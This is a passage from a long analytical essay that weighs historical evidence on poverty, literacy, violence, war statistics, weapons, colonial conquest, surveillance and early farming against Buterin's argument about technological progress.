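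They find that urban labourers in all five regions generally earned enough to keep a family above the poverty line, except during famines, wars and large-scale dispossession. They conclude that 90% of humanity was probably never extremely poor in normal times. After each region joined the capitalist economy, wages and heights fell and mortality rose. They date sustained improvement from the 1880s in north-western Europe and from the middle of the twentieth century elsewhere, and they link it to labour movements, independence from colonial rule and public services. They admit that further research is needed to establish the causes.

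This evidence has problems too. Most people before 1800 lived in the countryside, and many did not work for wages, so a town labourer's pay may not represent them. We also do not know whether such a labourer could find 250 days of work. In Europe, wages around 1500 were unusually high because plague had made workers scarce, so some decline was likely as the population recovered. In the Americas, diseases that Europeans brought caused much of the early rise in deaths.

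Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell answered the objection about GDP in *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* (2019). They wrote that economic historians do try to include food that families grew for themselves, and that records of health and hunger also point to a very poor past. Pinker accused Hickel of romanticising life before industry. The optimists have a good point, since about half of all children once died before 15, but child deaths are an imperfect measure of poverty. The economist Angus Deaton observed in *The Great Escape* (2013) that the families of English dukes lived no longer than ordinary people until about 1750, because money could not yet buy protection from infection.

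Sullivan and Hickel reply that attempts to count home production are inadequate. They quote the economist Martin Ravallion, who first drew the chart that Pinker made famous, acknowledging that measured growth is too high when household production moves into the market. Nobody has good enough records to say how large the error is.

Researchers who use baskets also disagree with each other, which seems to me more serious than the disagreement about GDP. In *Poverty and the Labor Market* (2020), Allen estimated that 5–10% of the English were extremely poor in 1688 and that extreme poverty had disappeared there by the nineteenth century. Moatsos's figure for the United Kingdom in 1820 is 80%. The United Kingdom included Ireland, which was poorer, and Allen assumed that people before about 1840 could manage with less clothing and lighting. Even so, the two estimates are about 70 points apart,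 despite using closely related methods on one of the best-documented economies in the world. For India, Allen's figure is 23% in 1810, from a survey of a single region, and Moatsos's is 65% in 1820.

Allen also found that enslaved Americans in the mid-nineteenth century consumed slightly more than his poverty line. By that standard they were not extremely poor, which shows that the line is a narrow measure of well-being.

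### What survives of the long decline

The two sides disagree less about timing than their rhetoric suggests. Moatsos's data, which Roser uses, show no long-run improvement in most of Asia before 1950. Between 1820 and 1950, the poverty rate rose from 78% to 82% in East Asia and fell only from 69% to 67% in South and South-East Asia, while in western Europe it fell from 73% to 21%. Moatsos's data and Sullivan and Hickel's work therefore both suggest that most Asians gained little or nothing from the first 130 years of the industrial age.

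The dispute is also mainly about capitalism, while Buterin's claim is about technology. Even if Sullivan and Hickel are right that public services and independence movements did more for the poor than markets, vaccines and fertiliser could still have been essential. But if sustained progress outside Europe began around 1950, as their work suggests, the record of progress for most of humanity covers about 75 years instead of 200.

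In 2019, Hickel and the economist Charles Kenny published a list of points they agreed on about the period since 1980. They agreed that the shares of people living below $1.90 and below $7.40 a day were both falling, and that people under either line had more to spend than before. Hickel also accepts that people now live longer. He objects to calling the fall in poverty a victory for free markets, since much of it took place in China, where the state directed industry and supported exports.

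China's part was very large. By Moatsos's count, the number of extremely poor people in the world fell by about 1.24 billion from its 1995 peak to 2018, and China accounted for 739 million of that, or 60%. In *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre attributed close to three quarters of the worldwide fall since about 1980 to China, using the $1.90 line. Poverty also fell sharply in other countries. Mahler mentions South Korea, which went from widespread poverty to almost none, and the World Bank estimates that poverty in India fell from 16.2% in 2011–12 to 2.3% in 2022–23, by the line in use before June 2025.

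The two sides disagree when poverty is measured by the cost of a basket of basic goods instead of a fixed dollar line. At $1.90 a day, China's poverty rate fell from 66% in 1990 to 19% in 2005. Sullivan and Hickel's basket figures show the rate rising from 0.2% to 24% over the same years, with a peak of 68% in 1995, as the government dismantled price controls and food became more expensive. Using the basket measure, a ZNetwork article from Hickel's side of the debate reported that the number of extremely poor people worldwide rose from 1.01 billion in 1980 to 1.20 billion in 2011, although their share of the population fell by almost six percentage points.

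The estimate of world poverty in 1990 depends heavily on Chinese food prices. The government fixed them very low, so nearly everyone in China could afford the basket at official prices. Moatsos called this result unrealistic in 2021, because shops may not have had the food at those prices. He calculated an alternative on different assumptions, in which nearly everyone in China counted as poor, but found it no more believable. He used the average of the two poverty rates, 42%. China had more than a fifth of the world's people, so the choice between the extremes changes the world poverty rate for 1990 by about 20 points.

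Sullivan and Hickel answer that many studies show China's public system did deliver food and health care. Moatsos later joined them in writing *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China*, which argues that the reforms dismantled systems that had given people access to food and housing. Their case is a reasonable warning that money incomes can rise while essentials become harder to afford. But I find a rate of 0.2% hard to believe, because China rationed grain, and a low price is weak evidence of how much a family could eat if it wasn't allowed to buy more.

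### Where progress has stalled

Poverty has stopped falling. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that about one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, the same rate as in 2019. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today.

In 2025 the Bank still projected a small fall in extreme poverty, to 9% of the world's people by 2030. In its 2026 report, however, it warns that if economies grow only as fast as in the past decade, both the rate and the number of poor people will be higher in 2030 than they are now. Mahler finds that if every country continued on its current path, the rate would rise to about 15% by 2050, with more than 600 million additional people in extreme poverty.

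The reversal is partly due to where people live. Countries such as China and South Korea have almost no extreme poverty left, so they can no longer lower the world rate. According to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*, 71% of extremely poor people now live in sub-Saharan Africa. Populations in countries with poverty rates above 10% are growing by nearly 2.5% a year, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. World poverty can therefore rise even if every country makes some progress.

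Many countries are making no progress against poverty. About half of the world's poor live in eight countries, and over the past decade poverty has increased in five of them: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from war, poor economic management or serious corruption. These countries can buy phones, vaccines and solar panels that nobody had in 1990. Better technology evidently does not reduce poverty by itself when a country is at war or its government cannot function.

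### How many people can read

Literacy has risen even more than poverty has fallen. In Our World in Data's long series, 12% of the world's adults could read and write in 1820 and 42% in 1960. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, now puts the figure at about 88%. It counted 739 million young people and adults without basic literacy in 2024.

The early part of this series is based largely on signatures. From 1754, couples marrying in England had to sign a register, and those who could not write made a mark. In the early 1840s about two thirds of grooms and half of brides signed. Historians use such registers as a rough test of literacy, though a signature doesn't prove that somebody could write anything else. The test can also miss people who could read, because schools taught reading before writing and many poor children left before learning to write. In Sweden, the Lutheran clergy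 tested whole households on reading, and by the late eighteenth century most Swedes could read, although many could not write.

Nineteenth-century censuses began to ask people whether they could read, and the head of the household often answered for everyone. Most modern figures still depend on what people tell an interviewer, and some countries assume that anyone with enough years of school is literate. The resulting estimates sometimes conflict. A UNESCO survey in the 1950s estimated world literacy at about 56% around 1950, while the long series gives only 42% for ten years later.

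Reading tests give lower figures. *Literacy for Life* (UNESCO, 2005) describes a Moroccan study in which 45% of people said they were literate but only 33% passed a basic test. *The State of Global Learning Poverty* (World Bank and partners, 2022) estimates that 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text before the pandemic, and that school closures raised this to about 70%. Most of those children will count as literate when they are adults. Even in rich countries, about a quarter of adults scored at the lowest levels in the OECD's 2023 *Survey of Adult Skills*, which means they struggle with anything beyond short, simple texts.

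The quality of schooling has not always improved as more children attended school. *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (Le Nestour, Moscoviz and Sandefur, 2022) uses surveys that ask women to read one sentence from a card. In many countries, among women with five years of schooling, younger generations were less likely to be able to read the sentence. Overall literacy still rose because far more girls went to school.

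Literacy has still clearly risen since 1820, when one adult in eight could sign a register. Most adults can now read at least a sentence. But the 88% estimate includes people who can read only a little, and far fewer can read a newspaper comfortably.

### Why governments taught people to read

Technology made mass literacy affordable. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar estimated that the price of books fell by about two thirds in the fifty years after Gutenberg began printing in the 1450s. In the nineteenth century, steam presses and wood-pulp paper made newspapers and schoolbooks cheap enough for ordinary families to buy. Yet most people in the world still could not read in 1820, when Europe had had printing for more than 350 years and China for about a thousand.

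The main change after 1820 was that states built schools and made children attend them. In *Raised to Obey* (2024), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that rulers feared disorder and hoped schools would teach the children of the poor to obey. Most governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling well before they became democracies, so they were not simply giving voters what they wanted.

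The timing supports this in several countries. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763 after years of peasant unrest, and France passed its main primary school law in 1833, three years after a revolution. Across Europe and Latin America, Paglayan found that primary enrolment tended to grow faster after civil wars. Her most telling comparison is from Chile, where the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled in the civil war of 1859. A general wish to modernise the country would not easily explain that pattern. Her account also helps explain the poor test results, since a school can teach children to sit still and respect the state without teaching them to read well.

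Schooling spread for other reasons besides fear of revolt. Protestant churches wanted people to read the Bible, which explains much of Sweden's early lead in literacy. Governments that had lost wars wanted better soldiers. In the northern United States, many towns paid for schools long before any central authority required them to. Demand from industry seems to have mattered less at the start than one might expect. England had factories by the 1770s but no national system of elementary schools until 1870.

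This history makes literacy weaker evidence for Buterin's argument than life expectancy is. A printing press helps only children whom someone teaches to read, whereas a vaccine protects a child whatever the government's motives for supplying it. Technology made it cheaper for churches and states to teach people to read, which they did for their own reasons. Literacy also helped technology spread, because engineers, nurses and farmers who could read were better able to use new inventions. Counting the rise of literacy as a benefit of technology, and then also counting the inventions that literate people made, is partly double counting.

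## War, murder and military technology

Technology's role is harder to see in the decline of violence than in the other familiar trends. Vaccines help people live and cheap books help them read, but much technology exists to kill or threaten people.

### Murder since the Middle Ages

Medieval English coroners had to investigate sudden deaths, so historians know more about murder than about most other crimes of the period. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner assembled several hundred local estimates from such records across Europe. In England, the rate fell from about 23 killings a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to 7 in the sixteenth, 1.5 in the eighteenth and 0.9 in the late twentieth. Italy's rate started at around 56 and was still above 10 in the nineteenth century, but it also eventually fell below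 2.

The early rates are rough because clerks missed some killings and historians have to guess the populations of medieval towns. But even half of Eisner's figure for England would be more than twelve times the modern rate.

Murder rates can also fall because more victims survive. *Murder and Medicine* (2002), by Anthony Harris and colleagues, compared American murders with serious assaults between 1960 and 1999. The police recorded far more assaults over that period, but a much smaller share of the victims died, which the paper attributes to ambulances, trauma centres and better surgery. It estimated that with 1960 medicine, the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 murders a year in the late 1990s instead of 15,000 to 20,000. That estimate is probably too high, because victims became more willing to report assaults and the police recorded more of the less serious ones, so the average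 recorded assault would have become less deadly even without better medicine.

Medicine can't explain much of the European decline, though. England's rate had already fallen from 23 to 1.5 by the eighteenth century, before surgeons had anaesthetics or antiseptics. Eisner points to stronger states, whose courts replaced private revenge, and to a slow growth in self-control that the sociologist Norbert Elias had described in 1939. Murder became rarer even as weapons improved and pistols spread through Europe. The rise in life expectancy already includes the stabbing and shooting victims whom medicine saved, so we shouldn't count them again as a decline in violence.

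### War deaths since 1400

Nobody kept comparable records of early wars. The political scientist Peter Brecke collected historians' estimates for conflicts since 1400 that killed at least 32 people in a year. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) converts these estimates into yearly deaths per 100,000 people. The series includes civilian deaths and is meant to include deaths from hunger and disease. Brecke calls his catalogue unfinished and thinks it could easily grow by 20% or more. The gaps are worst for the distant past and for places outside Europe. For conflicts with no known death toll, Our World in Data enters the minimum of 32. The missing conflicts and the minimum entries both make early death rates look lower than they were.

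The resulting line fluctuates widely, with its highest peaks during the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century and the two world wars. It has no obvious long-run trend.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, eight of them between states. Both numbers are the highest since its records began in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians. The toll from these attacks was more than five times as high as in 2024, mainly because of massacres in Sudan.

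Only 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, and 2022 have been worse since 1989. Poleg, who charts the Uppsala data, puts the 2022 total near 317,000. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that conflicts involving states caused more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

These numbers are still small compared with those of the world wars. In a population of about 8.2 billion, 244,600 deaths is 3 per 100,000. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity in six years, or 500 per 100,000 each year. The Uppsala count is conservative and leaves out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. Even if the full toll in 2025 was ten times higher, the death rate was less than a tenth of the Second World War's.

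### The case for a decline

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* makes the best-known case that violence of nearly every kind has fallen. Pinker covers murder, torture, slavery and cruel punishments as well as war, and usually measures deaths per head. He emphasizes the "Long Peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period since 1945. No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, and western European states, which used to go to war with one another frequently, have stopped doing so.

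Pinker attributes the decline in violence to trade, governments that keep order, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers, and reasoning. He concludes that weapons have had no consistent effect on the amount of violence. In his account, technology contributes mostly indirectly, for instance through printed books that let readers imagine other people's lives. So even if he is right about the trend, the decline in violence supports Buterin's argument less than the fall in child mortality does.

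Some of the evidence for earlier centuries is very shaky. When Pinker ranks history's worst atrocities by their share of the world's population, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China comes first, with 36 million deaths, and the Second World War comes ninth. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives estimates for the rebellion from 8 to 36 million and notes that the true number could be even lower. Historians had inferred the toll from a fall in the number of people on tax registers, but the rebellion may also have reduced the number of officials available to count them. The world's population was about 240 million, so 36 million deaths would be 15% of humanity and 8 million would be 3.3%, almost the same share as in the Second World War.

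Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by population. The computer scientist Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, points out that the world's population has grown so fast that deaths per head will nearly always appear to decline, even if wars are as frequent and as large as ever. Dividing by world population also assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. These are good objections if we want to know whether states have become more peaceful. But deaths per head are the right measure of an ordinary person's risk of dying in a war, and the fairer comparison with life expectancy, which is also an average per person.

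### Why a long quiet spell proves little

The main statistical objection to Pinker is that the sizes of wars follow a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that rare, enormous wars account for much of the total. Averages from short records are therefore misleading.

Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed such a distribution, with the same average as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would meet a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

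Many researchers describe war sizes with a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at about 1.53 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The share of wars that kill more than x people is then proportional to x^(−0.53). Since 10^(−0.53) is about 0.3, about three in ten wars that reach a given size grow to at least ten times that size.

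Cirillo and Taleb also found very fat tails in 565 conflicts since the year 1, including civil wars and the mass killings of some dictatorships. Like Clauset's power law, their curve has an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore transform the data to move the upper limit, the world's population, to infinity, fit the curve to the transformed data, and convert the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, this gives an average of about 37 million deaths. The recorded average is only 18 million because the largest possible wars haven't happened yet.

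By Cirillo and Taleb's count, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random, the chance of a gap of at least 60 years is e^(−60/93), or about 52%, so six decades without one are no evidence that the risk has fallen. They conclude that the data support neither a change nor the absence of one, but elsewhere in the paper they treat Pinker's thesis as refuted, which is a stronger claim than this calculation can support.

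Clauset, building on a paper from 2018, tested the Long Peace with simulated histories:

1. Take the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and keep the years in which they started.
2. Give each war a number of battle deaths drawn at random from the 95 real ones, so that a war's date has no effect on its size.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the result includes a spell as quiet as 1940–2003.

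He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. This drop could be due to chance. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a spell at least as long and as quiet, although nothing in the simulation made war less deadly. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939.

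He then found that the quiet would have to last about another 100 years after 2003 to count as a trend by the usual statistical standard. The Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives a range of 100 to 140 years. A complete absence of large wars would have shortened the wait by only a few decades, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled out that scenario. If the process that produces wars hasn't changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% in any century.

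The political scientist Bear Braumoeller came to a similar view in *Only the Dead* (2019), using different measures. He examined separately how often states use force against each other and how deadly their wars become. States used force less often after the Cold War ended, but he found no long-run decline over two centuries, and wars that started were as likely as ever to grow very large.

### Evidence of a change, and Pinker's reply

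Other statisticians do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that put a break around 1950 or 1965, and one that also considers the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds a break in the same 95 wars that Clauset used, and tries to date it more precisely from the frequency of anti-war language in books. This dating requires the strong assumption that books and battle deaths changed at the same moment. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports a fall in the deadliness of large conflicts, but its algorithm started with 1914 and 1939 as likely turning points.

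The two sets of results can be reconciled. Clauset's test included only five large post-war conflicts, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. He accepts that something may have changed, and argues only that the change can't have been dramatic. The other studies may have found a real but moderate change. But they disagree by decades about when it happened, so it would be rash to rely heavily on them.

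Earlier writers also mistook a long peace for a lasting decline in war. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes an example from the historian Henry Thomas Buckle. In 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, he wrote that war was "steadily declining" and that Europe had recently enjoyed almost forty years of peace.

Pinker's *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012) replies to an early version of Taleb's criticism. He wrote that his book discusses power laws at length and describes a past decline in violence, without ever claiming that a catastrophic war has become impossible. He also relies on evidence other than the number of years without a major war. States have largely stopped annexing their neighbours, rich countries have abolished or shortened conscription, and murder, which doesn't have fat tails, has fallen too.

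This is a fair defence of the book, although some of that evidence is weaker now that Russia has annexed Ukrainian territory and several European countries have brought conscription back. The reply also supports Buterin's comparison of past harms and gains much more than his argument about future weapons. The comparison requires only the number of people who died, which is small beside the gains in life expectancy. But we can't judge what future weapons might do without knowing the underlying risk of a huge war, and we can't work that out from a few quiet decades.

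### Attack, defence and the death rate

Defensive accelerationism assumes that inventions can shift the offence-defence balance, since otherwise there would be little reason to favour defensive ones. In 2023 the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that large shifts are rare, relying mainly on Brecke's series. He wrote that armies fought with swords and horses in 1640 and with tanks and aircraft in 1940, yet deaths per head were about the same. Technology has improved fairly steadily, so it cannot easily explain a death rate that goes up and down.

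Tabarrok found the same stability in computing and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but neither hackers nor their targets have gained a lasting advantage. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks have not become noticeably more common. He suggests that the balance between attack and defense holds because attackers have to defend themselves too. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers. He was writing about AI, and concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it to upset the balance.

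Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that deaths per head don't measure the offence-defence balance, which describes a particular attacker and defender, usually two states in a dispute over territory. When defence is strong, a war may last longer and kill more people. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire made trenches very hard to capture, and millions died trying.

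O'Keefe thinks control of land would be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago must have held far less than 1%. This measure also has problems. Large states need roads, taxes and officials as well as military power, and the number of independent countries has risen greatly since 1945, which suggests that conquest has become harder.

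His better argument is that a temporary advantage is enough to destroy a people, who gain nothing if the balance recovers a century later. Long-run averages are therefore little comfort to anyone who might be on the losing side during a few bad decades.

O'Keefe also argued that the worst conflicts were becoming deadlier, because no war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year and several have done so in each century since. A commenter replied that with fat-tailed data, a handful of record years is weak evidence of a trend, and O'Keefe said this had shifted his view significantly. The statistical objection to Pinker, that a few quiet decades don't prove war is declining, therefore also applies to pessimists who cite a few terrible wars as proof that it is getting worse.

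Other readers pointed out that one person with a rapid-fire gun or explosives can kill far more people than one person with a sword, though this difference hardly affects a worldwide death rate. Another suggested that deadlier weapons and better battlefield medicine may have cancelled out, so the rate could stay flat despite two large changes. Tabarrok provides good evidence against the idea that better weapons steadily increase the share of people who die in war, but it doesn't establish that the balance between attackers and defenders stays the same.

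### Why weapons differ from vaccines

In 2023, when American military technology was helping to defend Ukraine, Buterin found it easy to see how that technology could do good. But he doesn't extend his optimism to weapons in general, because that would mean betting that one government will stay both good and dominant. In his 2026 essay, he quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls violence a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for bad people as for good ones.

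Weapons also differ from most of the inventions behind longer lives because military advances often don't add up across the world as medical ones do. A vaccine still protects a country's people, and usually protects them better, when the neighbouring country has it too, but a new rifle is most useful while the enemy doesn't have it. Once both armies have the rifle, both have paid for it and may be no safer than before. We therefore can't infer much about what better weapons will do from the record of vaccines and sewers.

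### Nuclear arsenals and false alarms

Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, so they have barely affected the statistics of violence. They may even have reduced violence. Gaddis and other historians argue that the superpowers avoided fighting each other partly because a nuclear war would have destroyed both. Pinker is sceptical, because countries without nuclear weapons have also become less inclined to fight each other, and nuclear states have often failed to frighten weaker opponents. If Gaddis is right, nuclear weapons have made great-power wars rarer and the worst possible war much larger, but only the first effect appears in the historical record.

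*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study from the British think tank Chatham House, lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when states came close to using nuclear weapons. The details vary a good deal:

- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to one officer on board, the captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing.
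- **November 1979.** Screens at American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings the following June.
- **September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five.
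- **January 1995.** Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Nobody can say how likely a launch was in any of these cases. People caught every mistake, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to order a strike. But in 1962 and 1983 much depended on individual judgement. One reason Buterin gives for not handing such decisions to machines is that humans have prevented nuclear wars.

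The danger has diminished in that there are fewer nuclear warheads. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm that monitors armaments, estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for military use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the deaths that statisticians count. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The expected number of deaths is a million a year, about four times the number Uppsala recorded for all organised violence in 2025. The true chance could be much higher or lower, and eighty years without such a war is too short a record to pin it down. Any estimate of technology's harms should include some allowance for this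 risk, which figures for life expectancy and war deaths leave out.

### Conquest outside Europe

Colonial conquest is a better test of whether the strongest technological power can be trusted. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that industrial technology made nineteenth-century conquests much cheaper. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% by 1914.

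Headrick describes how inventions helped at each stage:

1. Steamboats carried soldiers and guns up rivers that sailing ships could not easily use. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, the iron steamer *Nemesis* towed British warships and attacked Chinese forts and junks far upriver.
2. Quinine protected Europeans from malaria. About a third of the Europeans on an expedition up the Niger in 1841 died. On another voyage up the river in 1854, the crew took quinine every day and nobody died.
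3. Rifles that loaded from the back, and later machine guns, let small forces defeat large armies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 11,000 Sudanese soldiers died, compared with fewer than 50 on the British and Egyptian side.
4. Railways, steamships and telegraph cables then made it practical to govern and exploit what the armies had taken.

Quinine saved many lives as a medicine, but it also opened much of tropical Africa to invasion. Inventors and chemists had no way to limit it to saving lives.

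Technology was only one cause of these conquests. European governments and companies also wanted land, labour and markets, and they often relied on local allies and recruits. The technological advantage did not last everywhere. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery, and its army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. In the Congo, however, the advantage lasted long enough for forced labour, hunger and disease to kill millions under King Leopold's rule. Conquests like these are the background to Buterin's remark about the industrial revolution outside Europe.

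These cases are strong evidence against trusting the dominant power. In 1898 Britain was one of the richest and most technologically advanced countries in the world. It had a parliament and a free press, and it used machine guns to conquer Sudan. These cases are also the most likely to be missing from Brecke's catalogue, because it has gaps outside Europe.

### Control at a distance

Technology can also strengthen governments against their own people, as Buterin concedes when he links modern transport to the totalitarian states of the 1940s. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why old empires could not closely control distant places.

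Soviet deportations fit his account well. In February and March 1944, the security forces rounded up almost half a million Chechens and Ingush and sent them to Central Asia by rail, most of them within about a week. No earlier government could have moved so many people so far in that time. Yet mass killing doesn't need modern transport or weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many with machetes, although radio broadcasts helped direct and encourage the killing.

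Rulers have also feared the same inventions. The banker Wriston (2007) writes in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* that Emperor Francis I of Austria refused permission for a steam railway in 1835 because it might bring revolution. Stalin reportedly turned down a modern telephone system for much the same reason. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, opponents of the coup spread news through Relcom, a computer network that connected the capital to 80 other Soviet cities. Communications technology can evidently help either side, and who controls the network matters a great deal.

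Surveillance used to need a great many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants, or roughly one person for every 60 citizens. Buterin worries that automation removes this limit, because a government can now let a protest go ahead and use cameras to identify the participants afterwards.

China's Xinjiang region offers partial support for that. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app and found that it flagged people for investigation if they used an unusual amount of electricity or left their registered area without permission. The authorities also hired tens of thousands of extra police, so the system guided police work rather than replacing it. Statistics on war and murder leave out almost all of this harm, because a government that monitors its people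 closely may not need to kill many of them.

### The price of weapons and a shifting lead

Countries pay for military technology even when they never use it. SIPRI (2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest it has recorded. That is $352 per person and 2.5% of world output. Spending has risen for eleven years in a row, and by 41% over the past decade after inflation. Some of this money buys protection. Ukraine spent about 40% of its national income on its armed forces in 2025 and is unlikely to have been better off without them, but it needs so much protection because Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its own forces.

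The figures also bear on the bet that one well-meaning power will stay ahead. The United States still accounts for a third of the world's military spending, but its spending went from 3.2 times China's in 2024 to 2.8 times in 2025. Most of the fall in American spending came from a sharp drop in military aid to other countries, and no new money was approved for Ukraine that year. Buterin had used Ukraine as an example of how American weapons could be a force for good, and within two years that example had become less secure.

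## When the gains from a technology came late or went to others

Weapons often help one side by harming the other, but peaceful inventions can also leave people worse off when the benefits come long after the costs or go to somebody else. Whether such an invention did more good than harm depends on which years and whose lives we count. The adoption of farming, British industrialisation and the cotton gin are all examples.

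### What farming did to the first farmers

People began to farm in the Middle East about 12,000 years ago, and people in several other regions later did so independently. Their skeletons give some idea of their health, because children who eat badly or are often ill grow less, and many develop grooves in their tooth enamel or porous patches in the skull. Early farmers tend to have more of these marks than the hunter-gatherers before them, and in most places they were shorter. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling heights in 14 analyses covering Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas, though in a few regions people stayed the same height or grew taller. The usual explanations, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and diseases that spread in permanent settlements.

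Early European farmers may have had shorter skeletons because their health was worse, or because the farmers who migrated into Europe had genes for shorter bodies. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tested whether genes explained the difference, using 167 ancient Europeans whose bones had yielded DNA. They estimated each person's height from the long bones, predicted it separately from gene variants that affect height in modern Europeans, and compared the two. After accounting for these genetic predictions, the first farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers. Most of that gap had closed by the Iron Age, more than 4,000 years later.

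This is much less than the difference of about 10 cm that some earlier studies found in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. It is also uncertain, because when Marciniak and colleagues allowed for ancestry as well, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the study, with 160 people, the genetic scores explained only about 4% of the variation in height, so adjusting for them can't have removed much of the influence of genes.

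Farming wasn't the only reason people got shorter. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) found that people in and around Italy had been getting shorter for thousands of years before farming arrived there about 8,100 years ago. Heights reached their lowest point about 6,500 years ago and then slowly recovered. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a recovery in central and south-eastern Europe that took 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

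The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the case against farming in his 1987 essay *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. He argued that farming brought malnutrition, epidemics and deep class divisions, and that it spread because farmers could outnumber healthier hunters and drive them off the land. One of his main examples was Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois, where life expectancy at birth apparently fell from 26 years to 19 after people began to grow maize intensively.

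That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when people have more children, a larger share of the dead are young, even if the risk of dying at each age hasn't changed. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues added that marks on bones take time to form, so a skeleton with many marks may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others quickly. Diamond may also have described hunter-gatherers too favorably. *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a reply on the Equitable Growth website, doubts that they had any less murder, rape or kidnapping than farmers did.

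The best-known reply to Diamond, *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people* (Freethought Blogs, 2016), points out that most people now alive would not exist without farming, and criticizes Diamond for never defining "mistake". Before farming, the world probably had only a few million people. Farmers could also feed people who did other work, which eventually included inventing vaccines.

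Buterin advises people to compare the present with 1,000 years ago to see the direction of change. A villager in Italy 6,500 years ago who could have made that comparison would have seen people getting shorter, and might reasonably have concluded that farming was a failure. In this case, a thousand years was too short to show how farming would turn out.

### Britain's slow wages

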